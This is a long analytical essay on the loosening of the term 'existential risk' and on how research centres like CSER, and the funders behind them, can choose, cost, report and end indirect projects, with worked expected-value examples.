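Researchers may widen the use of the term if they revise its definition openly and give their reasons, so that readers can see the change and disagree with it. For example, in their review for the United Nations, Sundaram and Mani define existential risks as those that could cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, leaving out Bostrom's reference to humanity's potential.

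Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh think it may be difficult to set strict limits on what the field studies, because some risks remain undiscovered. They are probably right, but a field can study things that its central term doesn't cover. Existential-risk researchers can study crop failures without calling each one an existential risk, just as cancer researchers study smoking without calling it a cancer.

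Careful people can also change a definition without meaning to. Bostrom's 2013 definition, as Cremer and Kemp quote it, refers to humanity's "potential for desirable future development". Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the same paper for their definition but leave out "desirable", probably only to shorten it. Without that word, it is less clear that a permanent but technologically advanced tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe, because such a world could go on developing.

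Everyday use of the term "existential risk" is mostly harmless. "Existential" is an ordinary adjective, and a journalist who calls streaming an existential risk to cinemas makes it clear that cinemas are what might cease to exist.

Co-option happens when people promoting another cause use the label to gain the attention or money that the narrow meaning attracts. This could happen with a definition from climate research, although the researchers themselves have not done it. Huggel and colleagues (2022) defined an existential risk as one that threatens the survival and basic needs of an individual, a community, a nation or humanity at large. That definition is reasonable for people about to lose their island to the sea. But a fundraiser would be switching meanings if they used it to call the loss of the island an existential risk, then argued that existential risks should come first because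 they threaten all future generations.

The table compares Bostrom's definition of existential risk with the one written for the United Nations and the one from Huggel and colleagues, to show how much depends on which definition is used.

| Possible future | Bostrom | United Nations review | Huggel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every human dies | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Society collapses worldwide and never recovers | Counts | Counts | Counts |
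| Humanity lives well for a billion years without major new technology | Counts, on Cremer and Kemp's reading | Does not count | Does not count |
| Rising seas make one island nation uninhabitable | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

### What the evidence shows about "existential risk"

Sundaram and Mani searched two academic databases for publications up to 2024. Scopus returned 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", while Web of Science returned 244 and 76. "Existential risk" was more than three times as common in both, but that doesn't show that the term has lost its meaning, because specialists may prefer it. Sundaram and Mani call their analysis crude and warn that such searches also find irrelevant publications, for example on existential risks to a particular industry, but they don't say how many.

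Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437 documents. They grouped documents that cited the same works, read titles and abstracts from each group, and discarded a group if most of the team thought it irrelevant. One discarded topic was the risk to a person from an illness. They expected more of these false matches from "existential risk", which people use for "a wide range of things", than from "global catastrophic risk", which almost only specialists use.

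The team kept 1,105 documents, about a third of the total, but the rest did not necessarily misuse the term. The team dropped roughly half of all the documents because they shared too few references with the main group, and some of those had incomplete reference lists in the database. The documents dropped for this reason included Cremer and Kemp's paper and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, neither of which uses "existential risk" casually.

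The method offers a weak clue about where loose use comes from. Researchers who learned the phrase from existential-risk specialists would probably cite some of the same works as those specialists. If many of the loose users cite none of those works, they may have taken the phrase from ordinary English. Someone would have to read the discarded documents to check this, and the missing references would still be a problem.

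The GDELT Project's *We're Talking More And More About 'Existential Threats' Since 2014* measured how much airtime on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News mentioned an "existential threat". The amount rose steadily after 2014. Much of the early discussion was about the Islamic State, which was extremely dangerous to the people in its reach but was not a plausible cause of human extinction. The increase began before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started work in September 2015, so CSER's later projects can't have started it. However, "existential threat" is a different phrase from "existential risk", and the GDELT Project didn't record what was supposed to be under threat.

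Lawmakers have used the terms broadly too. The 2022 American law on global catastrophic risk, as Sundaram and Mani quote it, covers events severe enough to cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to civilisation. Since either is enough, a very long power cut might qualify. The law also gives a single list of examples for "global catastrophic and existential threats", without saying which are which. A broad definition may suit a law about emergency planning, but an official who learned the terms from this law would not learn that existential risks are a much smaller category.

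The critic's worry that indirect projects caused the term to drift is plausible, but none of this evidence tests it. To test it, a researcher could draw 200 documents from each year and ask two readers to record who or what each document says is at risk, and whether the harm would be permanent. If 30% of uses were loose, a sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about six percentage points. The researcher would then have to trace where the people who used the term loosely had found it. If loose use rose among people who had worked with a centre on an indirect project, but not among similar people who hadn't, the critic would have a good case.

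### Nanotechnology, resilience and AI safety

Other terms with a longer history show the harm dilution can do. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized "nanotechnology" with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular machines that would build things atom by atom. Drexler also warned in it that machines able to copy themselves could be extremely dangerous. In 2000 the American government announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, which defined the subject mainly by size, as work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres. That definition included much chemistry and materials science unrelated to Drexler's machines.

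Drexler's account in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004) closely matches the five steps above. He argues that the idea of building with atoms, which he traces to the physicist Richard Feynman, made the word "nanotechnology" exciting. The wide definition then let scientists in unrelated fields benefit from that excitement. Leaders of the new funding coalition feared that public worry about dangerous machines would threaten their budgets, so they tried to exclude the original idea from nanotechnology. Drexler later used the term "atomically precise manufacturing" instead.

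Drexler is not a neutral source, and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that no mechanical arm could place individual atoms with the control Drexler's machines required. If Smalley was right, the public lost little when the money went elsewhere.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, offers a different explanation. He found that supporters of molecular nanotechnology had sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work. This annoyed established scientists, who then used their influence against those supporters. On this account, Drexler's supporters would have struggled to get funding even if no one else had used the word "nanotechnology". Still, because the word had come to cover products such as sunscreen, anyone who wanted to discuss the dangers of self-copying machines now had to explain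 which meaning they intended.

The case also shows that when a small field shares a word with a much larger and richer one, researchers in the larger field will probably determine what the word means. Jehn and colleagues count only about 150 documents a year on existential and global catastrophic risk. Climate science and ecology produce far more, so existential-risk researchers have good reason to be careful about sharing their central term with those fields.

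"Resilience" had a more mixed history. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling used it to describe how much disturbance an ecosystem can absorb while keeping the same basic relationships. By 2007, when Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax published *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience*, the word had spread to economics, planning and public policy. They listed ten definitions, some purely descriptive and others containing a judgement about what is good.

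In Holling's sense, a murky, polluted lake can be highly resilient, because it stays murky even after people stop polluting it. A manager who wants clear water has to overcome that resilience. If "resilient" means "good at coping", this sounds confused, and nobody can measure whether a policy has increased resilience until they choose a definition. Brand and Jax accepted that the vague sense helped people from different disciplines talk to each other, but they wanted ecologists to keep a precise sense alongside it.

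A label's meaning can drift even when the people using it have measurements, as the case of "AI safety" shows. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) asked whether tests of AI safety measure anything besides general ability. They combined many models' results on standard tests into one capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety test tracked that score. Many tracked it closely, including those for truthfulness and ethical judgement. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only trained a more capable model. This is a serious problem because the label would bring credit and money to work the company would have done anyway.

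In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. "Safety" had come to cover so much that the government chose another word to show what it was excluding. The government may also have had a political motive, since a few days earlier the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The new name is imprecise too, because "security" covers fraud as well as engineered diseases, and the institute went on to fund research on AI alignment. A new name can remove some unwanted meanings, but it brings others, and people have to learn it.

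### The case for a looser term

Keeping a term's meaning strict also has drawbacks. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer explained one benefit of loose terms in a 1989 paper on a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The museum depended on professional biologists, amateur naturalists, trappers, a wealthy patron and university administrators, who all wanted different things. They could work together because they shared what Star and Griesemer called "boundary objects", which mean something different to each group but are recognisable to all. For example, amateurs' maps of California showed trails and campsites and biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both used the same outline of the state.

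A volcanologist, an AI researcher and a disaster planner might all attend a meeting about "existential risk", although they would disagree about what the term covers. If the organiser insisted on settling the definition first, some of them might not come.

But the museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, also gave collectors exact instructions for preserving specimens and recording where they had found them. Without those records, the biologists could have done little with a trapper's catch. The example therefore supports using loose terms to bring people together and strict ones to record what they find. A conference can have "existential risk" in its title as long as contributors state in their papers which outcome they mean by it.

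Another objection is that the narrow definition isn't worth defending. Cremer and Kemp argue that it includes contested values, because somebody has to decide what humanity's potential is. They point out that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress, though few people would think those equally bad. Ord avoids specifying humanity's potential and suggests that people first make the world safe and then take a long time to decide what they want from the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell which threats to remove until we know what they threaten.

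Cremer and Kemp also find the definition too vague for a proper risk assessment, because it doesn't specify how much potential must be lost or how likely the loss must be to be permanent. They add that journalists repeatedly misreport Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

These are good criticisms, but they don't support using the term more loosely. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction and catastrophic risks separately from the ethical question of which futures are desirable, and that would require more precise terms. One drawback of their proposal is that a permanent world dictatorship might kill relatively few people, so it could fall outside both "extinction" and "catastrophe", although many people would want to prevent it as urgently as either.

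Some argue that nobody understands society well enough to separate existential risks neatly from other global catastrophes, which makes it harder to guard the term. If they are right, a centre can't confidently tell an ecologist that biodiversity loss is not an existential risk. However, people can agree on what a word means without knowing whether it applies in a particular case. Doctors who are unsure whether a tumour is malignant don't respond by calling every tumour malignant.

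Finally, using the term "existential risk" strictly may keep a small field small. The record so far is encouraging but not conclusive. Jehn and colleagues found that the literature grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although their count still includes some false matches. One branch, on feeding people after a global disaster, began around 2015 and drew directly on the field's founding works. Its researchers coined narrower terms, such as "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario" for volcanic winters and similar events, rather than stretching "existential risk" to cover their subject. But a small group of authors wrote most of the papers in that branch, so its output grew more than its membership did. Unfamiliar terms may have put some outsiders off.

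Researchers can also do useful work without the label. Jehn and other colleagues studied how seaweed could help feed people after a nuclear war, but did not mention existential or global catastrophic risk, so the later review's search missed the study, as it missed most research on nuclear war. A researcher who wants specialists to find a paper may need to use their terms in it.

### Practical measures

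The easiest precaution is to define existential risk on the first page of any report or proposal and, following Sartori's test, name one serious harm that the definition excludes. For example, a proposer could say that a pandemic like Covid-19 would not qualify. Proposers who can't name anything it excludes should not use the term.

A centre should also describe a contributor as a contributor. The United Nations' disaster-risk office did this fairly well in 2023, when it gave its note on extreme hazards the title *Hazards with escalation potential*. The title tells readers that a hazard might grow into a catastrophe, without claiming that it already is one. Most loose claims are easy to reword:

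| Loose wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|
| Biodiversity loss is an existential risk. | Biodiversity loss might raise existential risk if it made several major food regions fail together. Nobody has measured by how much. |
| The next pandemic is an existential threat. | The next pandemic could kill millions of people. An engineered disease might also threaten humanity's survival. |
| AI is an existential risk to journalism. | AI may put many newspapers out of business. |
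| Our course reduces existential risk. | Our course trains officials who may later work on preventing engineered pandemics. |

The clearer wording is less exciting and may be less persuasive to funders. That is partly intended, because the loose wording persuades people by implying more than the proposer can support.

"Global catastrophic risk" is often the better term for very large harms from which people could recover, but it also needs a threshold. Sundaram and Mani describe how that threshold has risen. An early definition set it at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. A later one required the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, and a 2022 proposal required the deaths of a quarter, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The 1918 influenza pandemic may have killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population. On that estimate, it was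 a global catastrophe by the first definition but not by the other two. These changes show that researchers can make a term stricter if they publish their reasons.

The last measure is to keep the label off indirect projects, which is harder for a centre with "existential risk" in its name. When CSER put its name to the business-school rankings report, some readers would have assumed that rankings had something to do with human extinction, whatever the report said. Such a centre can ask its partner to include a sentence explaining the connection, such as "CSER supports this work because climate change may make other global risks worse." It can also let its researchers contribute under their own names. If a partner insists on calling its subject an existential risk and the centre disagrees, the centre should leave its name off, even if that means losing a grant.

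A research centre's effort to protect the term is better spent on official definitions, which other people will copy, than on correcting every journalist who writes about existential risks to cinemas. If a ministry or a United Nations body is drafting a glossary, one well-argued comment from the centre can do more for the term than years of complaints about newspapers.

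## Choosing, reporting and stopping indirect projects

A centre can be wrong to take on an indirect project even if it describes the project accurately, without misusing the term "existential risk". Whether it should take the project on depends on what else its staff could do and how much direct work the centre and others already do.

### Why a mix can do better than direct work alone

The simplest reason is diminishing returns. Suppose the first researcher-year on a direct project lowers risk by ten units, the second by six, the third by three and the fourth by one, because the team does the most useful tasks first. The first year of an indirect project would lower it by four. A centre with four researcher-years does best to spend three on direct work and one on the indirect project, which gives 23 units instead of 20. A centre with two researcher-years should spend both on direct work.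 But if other organisations have already done the first two years of the direct work, even a small newcomer may do better with the indirect project.

Uncertainty about which projects will matter does not by itself justify funding a mix of them. Investors diversify because losing all their money would hurt them more than doubling it would help. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in existential risk doesn't have this reason to diversify. If one project has a higher expected effect than another and its returns don't diminish, splitting the budget between them lowers the expected reduction in risk, however uncertain both estimates are. Uncertainty does support a mix when a small project could reveal whether a larger one is worth doing, provided the centre is willing to change its plans in response to the result.

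The third reason is that researchers gain skills. A researcher will learn more about how a ministry sets its budget by working there than by reading about it. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, reports that CSER has placed researchers in government agencies to pass on findings about arms control, online regulation and other subjects. A second placement usually teaches less than the first. The benefit also depends on who goes, because whoever learns how an agency works should be the one who later makes requests of it.

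### A test for each project

People often call such a mix a "portfolio", a word that can be used to excuse any project. Every project, however weak, makes a list more varied, so variety can't justify including it. When Ó hÉigeartaigh defended indirect projects in 2019 as part of a "suite of activities", the critic replied that this didn't show CSER had the right mix.

A better test is to imagine dropping the project and moving its people and money to their next best use. The proposer should be able to say what would get worse, and "our programme would be narrower" isn't enough. Acceptable answers include the project's own effect on a risk and a specific benefit to other work, such as "the agency will not let our biosecurity team into its national exercise unless we have run these workshops."

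*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025), a guide for donors, has a section headed "Do Not Think Only On the Margin". One good reason for this advice is that projects can share costs. If six projects share an administrator, dropping any one of them saves none of her salary, so each looks cheap even if the six together are a poor use of money. A centre should therefore also apply the test to groups of projects that share costs or depend on each other.

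The comparison needs a common unit. In *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one participant made quick estimates in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The participant gave a campaign for a law on training advanced AI a 4% chance of success and estimated that success would cut the risk by one percentage point, so the campaign came to 400 microdooms. They put a year's work by an average graduate of an AI safety research programme at about 1.6.

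The participant called both estimates terrible but better than nothing. They are hard to compare because one covers a whole campaign and the other a single year of work. If the campaign took 50 person-years, it would yield eight microdooms per person-year. The participant also warned that a badly written law might raise the risk by five percentage points. If a good law and a bad one were equally likely, the campaign's expected effect would be minus 800 microdooms.

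In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out how far an outsider could get with such numbers. He worked through the questions he would have to answer about each organisation but did not reach estimates that could rank them. A centre has an easier task because it only needs to compare projects that compete for the same people.

### The good-by-association fallacy and mixed reports

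The critic's "good-by-association fallacy" has three steps:

1. Biodiversity loss is an important problem.
2. This project addresses biodiversity loss.
3. Therefore, this project is a good use of resources.

The conclusion can be false even if the first two statements are true, because neither covers how much the project would change the problem or what the same resources could do elsewhere. The critic thought outsiders were more likely to make this mistake when a centre listed direct and indirect projects together.

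CSER (2020) gave another such list a few months after the exchange, with activities under headings such as "Impact" and "Field-building". Under "Impact" it listed both a closed briefing on biosecurity for members of Parliament and a colleague's attendance at a policy centre's anniversary reception. Its papers included one on methods for estimating the likelihood of existential hazards and another on army size and coinage in the Western Roman Empire. An outsider may guess that the Roman paper belongs to research on how societies collapse, but can't tell whether it took time from more urgent work.

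Insiders may not know which projects are most valuable either. A reader of a later CSER presentation guessed that the centre's most valuable work was worth over 100 times its least valuable, and the CSER researcher who replied had no settled ranking.

Shared projects also make credit hard to judge. The APPG for Future Generations (2021), the parliamentary group mentioned earlier, wrote that Cambridge students set it up with CSER's support. In its 2020 report, CSER called it a group that "CSER founded". The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, a web page on the centre's impact, credits CSER's team with creating it. All three descriptions might be defensible, but only the group's own account would prompt a reader to ask what the students would have done without CSER.

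Organisations can fairly reply that they lack time to defend every item. Ó hÉigeartaigh ended his 2019 answer by apologising that other deadlines kept him from continuing. If defending each line of a report could take a director half a day, it would be sensible to publish fewer lines, or none. The critic saw this danger and said that they did not want to discourage such updates.

The criticism did not stop CSER from publishing a report in 2020, but many people elsewhere prefer privacy. The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on existential risk. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* that 13 of its grant recipients, who had received about $530,000 in total, asked for no public report. Another 25 asked for anonymity. Both groups may have had reasons unrelated to criticism. Reviewing is also hard work. Larks, who published an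 annual comparison of AI safety organisations for years, said in the evaluator discussion that it had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and that he was never sure how many people it helped.

A centre can give outsiders most of what they need in one line per item. CSER could have described three of its past activities like this:

| Activity | Purpose | What it used | What would show an effect |
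|---|---|---|---|
| Business-school rankings report | Indirect effect on climate risk | CSER's name and a little staff time | A major ranking gives more weight to sustainability teaching |
| Briefing on biosecurity in Parliament | Better coordination between departments | One speaker's preparation and visit | Members who attended press ministers on coordination |
| Anniversary reception | Contacts | One evening | No effect expected |

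Critics can check one or two lines closely instead of demanding a defence of the whole list, and they should count a frank "no effect expected" in the centre's favour.

### CSER's mix in 2026

CSER still does very different kinds of work. In June 2026 it published a report on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states could misuse advanced AI. The Turkish news agency Anadolu covered the report in *Експертите од Кембриџ предупредуваат* ("Cambridge experts warn"). A month earlier, the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* had announced a free textbook and online course on nuclear weapons, which CSER made with the University of Helsinki. CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, hopes that citizens who understand the weapons will demand more openness from their governments. Any effect on nuclear risk depends on many steps, but a free textbook can keep attracting readers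 for years at little extra cost.

In 2025 CSER launched a one-year master's course in global risk and resilience. Feder reports that the first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, who are moving into finance, the civil service, think tanks and other work. CSER plans to admit PhD students from autumn 2027. Anyone assessing the course should ask, as with any training programme, how many of its graduates would have done similar work without it.

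CSER has also joined role-playing exercises with military leaders to show them how easily their decisions can raise the risk of conflict. Amadae told Feder that it had been surprisingly easy to talk the officers into buying more kinds of weapons. The researchers learned something from this, but to show an effect on risk, they would need evidence that the officers later made different decisions.

The bond index is the most interesting item, because it grew out of Quigley's move from business-school rankings to investment. The University of Cambridge said in 2025 that the index would leave out companies that build new fossil-fuel infrastructure, along with banks and insurers that support them. If enough investors follow the index, those companies may find it harder or more expensive to borrow. A company could rejoin by changing its behaviour. The university and the United Nations staff pension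 fund planned to invest using the index.

This chain is shorter than the one through rankings, and the team designed it to be testable. Quigley began with a peer-reviewed paper, and a feasibility study followed before anyone approached the companies that produce indices. The researchers also said in advance that they would study whether the index affected the cost and volume of borrowing, so they can find out whether the early links hold. The index's effect on existential risk is still limited by how much climate change contributes to that risk.

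CSER can claim only part of the credit for the index. Feder attributes it to a CSER researcher, but the university credited its Department of Land Economy and Jesus College and did not mention CSER.

### What a project really costs

An indirect project's budget is not a reliable measure of how much it takes away from direct work. In 2020 CSER was hiring three people with a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project called *A Science of Global Risk*. One of them was to study how best to communicate global risks to the public. Because the foundation had paid for the project, CSER's other work lost mainly the time that this researcher's colleagues spent on recruiting, supervising and reporting.

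Part-funded posts are easier to misjudge. Suppose a foundation offers £60,000 towards a £100,000 post on volcanic eruptions, and the centre supplies the rest from money it could spend on anything. The post takes £40,000 and some supervision time from other work, though the accounts show a £100,000 project and the fundraiser may call it nearly free. If the centre will feel obliged to keep the researcher on when the grant ends, it should count that cost too.

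Funders can divide a project's cost by purpose. The Long-Term Future Fund split the cost of a psychologist's postdoctoral post with another fund because some of his research concerned the long-term future and some concerned effective altruism (*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision*, 2019). This is a sensible way to pay for mixed work, but it doesn't show which funder made the work possible. Bergal (2021) reports in *July 2021* that the fund paid $200,000 towards a $572,000 forecasting tournament and another donor paid the rest. If that donor would have covered the full cost, the fund's grant mainly freed $200,000 for whatever the donor did next. If the tournament needed both funders, neither should claim its whole effect.

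When an organisation is shorter of people than money, even a fully funded indirect project takes staff time away from direct work. The Long-Term Future Fund gave only a small grant to Ought, a non-profit working on AI alignment, because it understood that Ought was struggling more to hire than to raise money. An organisation in that position should budget for an indirect project in staff time.

Co-branding lends a partner the centre's reputation and may oblige the centre to defend work it didn't do, even though it costs no money. CSER's staff spent part of 2019 explaining a report that Quigley had mostly finished before she joined.

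### How funders have reasoned

An indirect project can be worth funding despite the many steps between it and any reduction in risk, if the grant is small. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports a $6,917 grant for a research assistant at CSER to work on applying the lessons of Covid-19 to global catastrophic risk. The fund called the project ambitious and said that success could shift global attitudes. This aim is vague, but if the fund normally pays $100,000 for one unit of risk reduction, the grant only had to buy about 0.07 units to match that rate.

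*GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025), by the charity Founders Pledge, offered a broader argument for reducing tension between great powers. Every potential catastrophe, it argued, requires international cooperation, which rivalry between countries such as America and China threatens. On its own, this argument would support any project that might improve relations between the two countries. Founders Pledge made a more specific case for a grant to research how to end a nuclear war after it has started. It named a hazard and a neglected problem, so another funder could dispute the case in detail.

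Some funders accept even longer causal chains. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 grants* (2025) included support for Existential Hope, a programme that aims to create attractive visions of the future, and for films and other digital content about AI's risks and opportunities. The film-makers can at least test whether viewers understand AI better afterwards, but it is harder to think of a result that would show the visions had failed.

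Proposers would learn more from refusals, but funders publish less about them. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund accepted 54% of applications in late 2021, excluding those it rejected at first sight. That rate doesn't show where the fund drew the line on indirect work. Bergal had also warned readers not to treat the fund's refusals as a sign of what Open Philanthropy, her employer, would do.

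Proposers also should not expect funders to make numerical estimates for them. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), someone answering for the fund guessed that its managers made explicit numerical estimates for 5–20% of grants. A sceptic in the evaluator discussion suggested that organisations publish their own rough estimates so that donors could at least see the assumptions.

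### One proposal from start to finish

In this invented case, a university centre wants to hold eight workshops over two years with a national disaster agency. The agency will revise its national risk assessment in 30 months. The centre hopes the new version will include a severe engineered pandemic, and that the government will then buy protective equipment for the people who run power, water and food supplies. If those services kept working, society would be less likely to collapse.

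The project would cost £220,000: £120,000 for the workshops, £60,000 for a part-time coordinator, and £40,000 for six months of a senior researcher's time, spread over the two years. A foundation has offered £150,000 that the centre can use only for disaster preparedness. The remaining £70,000, including the researcher's salary, would otherwise help small manufacturers of synthetic DNA install software that screens orders.

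Both projects address engineered pandemics, so the centre can measure each by the share of that risk it would remove, in parts per million. Nobody has to agree on how large the risk is. The centre estimates each link as follows:

- The agency has a 50% chance of including the scenario with the workshops and a 20% chance without them, so the workshops add 30 percentage points.
- If the scenario is in the assessment, the finance ministry has a 10% chance of paying for the equipment. After the last revision, it funded new measures for one of the 12 scenarios that the agency had added.
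- If the ministry pays, there is a 50% chance that the equipment stays usable and reaches workers in time.
- Equipment that worked would remove 100 parts per million of the risk.

Multiplying these figures gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 1.5 parts per million. The equipment would not be ready for four years. If the risk is spread evenly over 20 years, the project can affect 80% of it, which reduces the estimate to 1.2 parts per million.

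The screening project has a 40% chance of removing ten parts per million and would take effect after one year. Its expected effect is 0.4 × 10 × 0.95, or 3.8 parts per million.

The centre also claims benefits from contacts and credibility. It names the head of the agency's risk office and two planners as contacts, and plans one request, which is to ask the agency in month 30 to support a law requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders. It thinks the workshops would raise the chance of such a law from 5% to 8%, and that the law would remove 50 parts per million of risk. That adds 0.03 × 50, or 1.5 parts per million, which the same four-year lag reduces to 1.2, bringing the workshops' total to 2.4.

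Two other checks don't change the figure. The workshops might spread dangerous knowledge, so the scenario will cover deaths and staff absences but not how to make the pathogen. The title will be "Preparing for severe pandemics", because the country would recover from most of the pandemics under discussion. One sentence in the programme will explain that the worst might threaten humanity's survival.

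The centre could compare its estimate with a published figure from the APPG for Future Generations, which reported one "key policy win" for about every £35,000 it spent. At that rate, the workshops would produce six wins. The centre expects them to produce only 0.3 of an extra scenario, at more than £700,000 per scenario. The group was judging its own success, and a win need not involve new spending, but a 20-to-one gap is a good reason to ask whether the centre has been too pessimistic about the agency.

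On these figures the funder should decline, because the workshops would gain 2.4 parts per million, less than the 3.8 that the lost screening work would have gained. The table shows how changing each figure on its own affects the decision.

| Change | Workshops | Screening work lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.8 | Decline |
| The ministry's chance of paying is 25% | 4.2 | 3.8 | Accept |
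| The foundation pays £30,000 more | 2.4 | 2.2 | Too close to call |
| The centre never makes its request | 1.2 | 3.8 | Decline |
| The time lag is eight years | 1.8 | 3.8 | Decline |

The chance that the ministry will fund a scenario is the figure to investigate, because the decision reverses if it is above about 22%. One funded scenario out of 12 is too little evidence to rule this out. If the chance were 22%, the ministry would still fund at most one of 12 scenarios about a fifth of the time.

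The funder could therefore offer a four-month pilot, with one workshop and a meeting at the finance ministry. Suppose the pilot uses £7,000 of the unrestricted money, which would otherwise fund screening work worth 0.38 parts per million. The 10% estimate might combine a one-in-four chance that the ministry is interested, in which case it would pay with 40% probability, and a three-in-four chance that it would never pay. If the ministry is interested, the full series would be worth 6.0 parts per million, which is 2.2 more than the screening work it would replace. The pilot's expected gain is 0.25 × 2.2 − 0.75 × 0.38, or about 0.27 parts per million.

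This assumes that the centre can tell whether the ministry is interested. If an interested ministry gives an encouraging answer 80% of the time and an uninterested one does so 20% of the time, the same pilot loses about 0.2. The funder should decline the two-year series and pay for the pilot only if the ministry can respond with a commitment, such as a sum in its draft budget, rather than just polite encouragement at a meeting.

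### Deciding when to stop

The milestones should follow from the weakest link. For this project they might be:

- **Month 4:** The ministry has put money for protective equipment in its draft budget. If it hasn't, the project ends.
- **Month 12:** The agency's draft assessment includes the scenario and names an official who is responsible for it.
- **Month 30:** The centre makes its request about DNA screening, however good or bad its standing seems.
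- **Month 48:** Someone from outside the centre checks whether the equipment exists.

Holding the workshops on time isn't a milestone, because the centre could do that without the ministry ever becoming interested.

The grant should end on a fixed date unless the centre makes a new case for it, in competition with other proposals. Money already spent shouldn't count for or against continuing. If £180,000 of the £220,000 has gone, finishing only has to be worth the remaining £40,000. This can justify finishing a project that nobody should have started, but not a second series. Funders can also pay for one stage at a time. P4NE's *Cambridge 1.5°C-aligned corporate bond index* describes a grant of this kind, which ran for a year from November 2023 while the team tested whether such an index was feasible.

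Some effects will appear only after the project has ended. *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025) returned to the parliamentary group's record four years after its 2021 impact report, late enough to ask whether early wins had lasted. The writer had run the group's secretariat from 2019 to 2021 and later helped for one day a week. A funder can set aside a little money for such a review at the start, and should preferably give the job to someone who didn't work on the project.

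Between reviews, the people running a project can lose sight of its purpose. One sign is that they describe its aims differently after the results arrive. If the ministry refuses to pay and the centre then says that the workshops were always about "raising awareness", the funder should compare this with the original proposal. Descriptions can also shift more innocently. Feder writes that the bond index could help investors to avoid fossil fuels or AI, while the university described a method that covers only the fossil-fuel system. This may be a journalist's shorthand, but a centre that studies AI risk should correct it before a funder relies on it.

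Counting contacts as results is another sign. CSER's 2020 report cited its 8,542 Twitter followers and more than 7,000 newsletter subscribers as evidence that it could reach more people with its research. Those numbers do measure reach, but they would be misleading if CSER used them to show that a risk had fallen.

Finally, a funder can ask which indirect projects the centre has refused, and why. A centre with good contacts will get many offers, and they can't all be better than the direct work its staff would otherwise do. If it has accepted 20 in a row, it is probably not comparing them with that work. A short private list of refusals, with a one-sentence reason for each, would be better evidence of judgement than a longer list of achievements.
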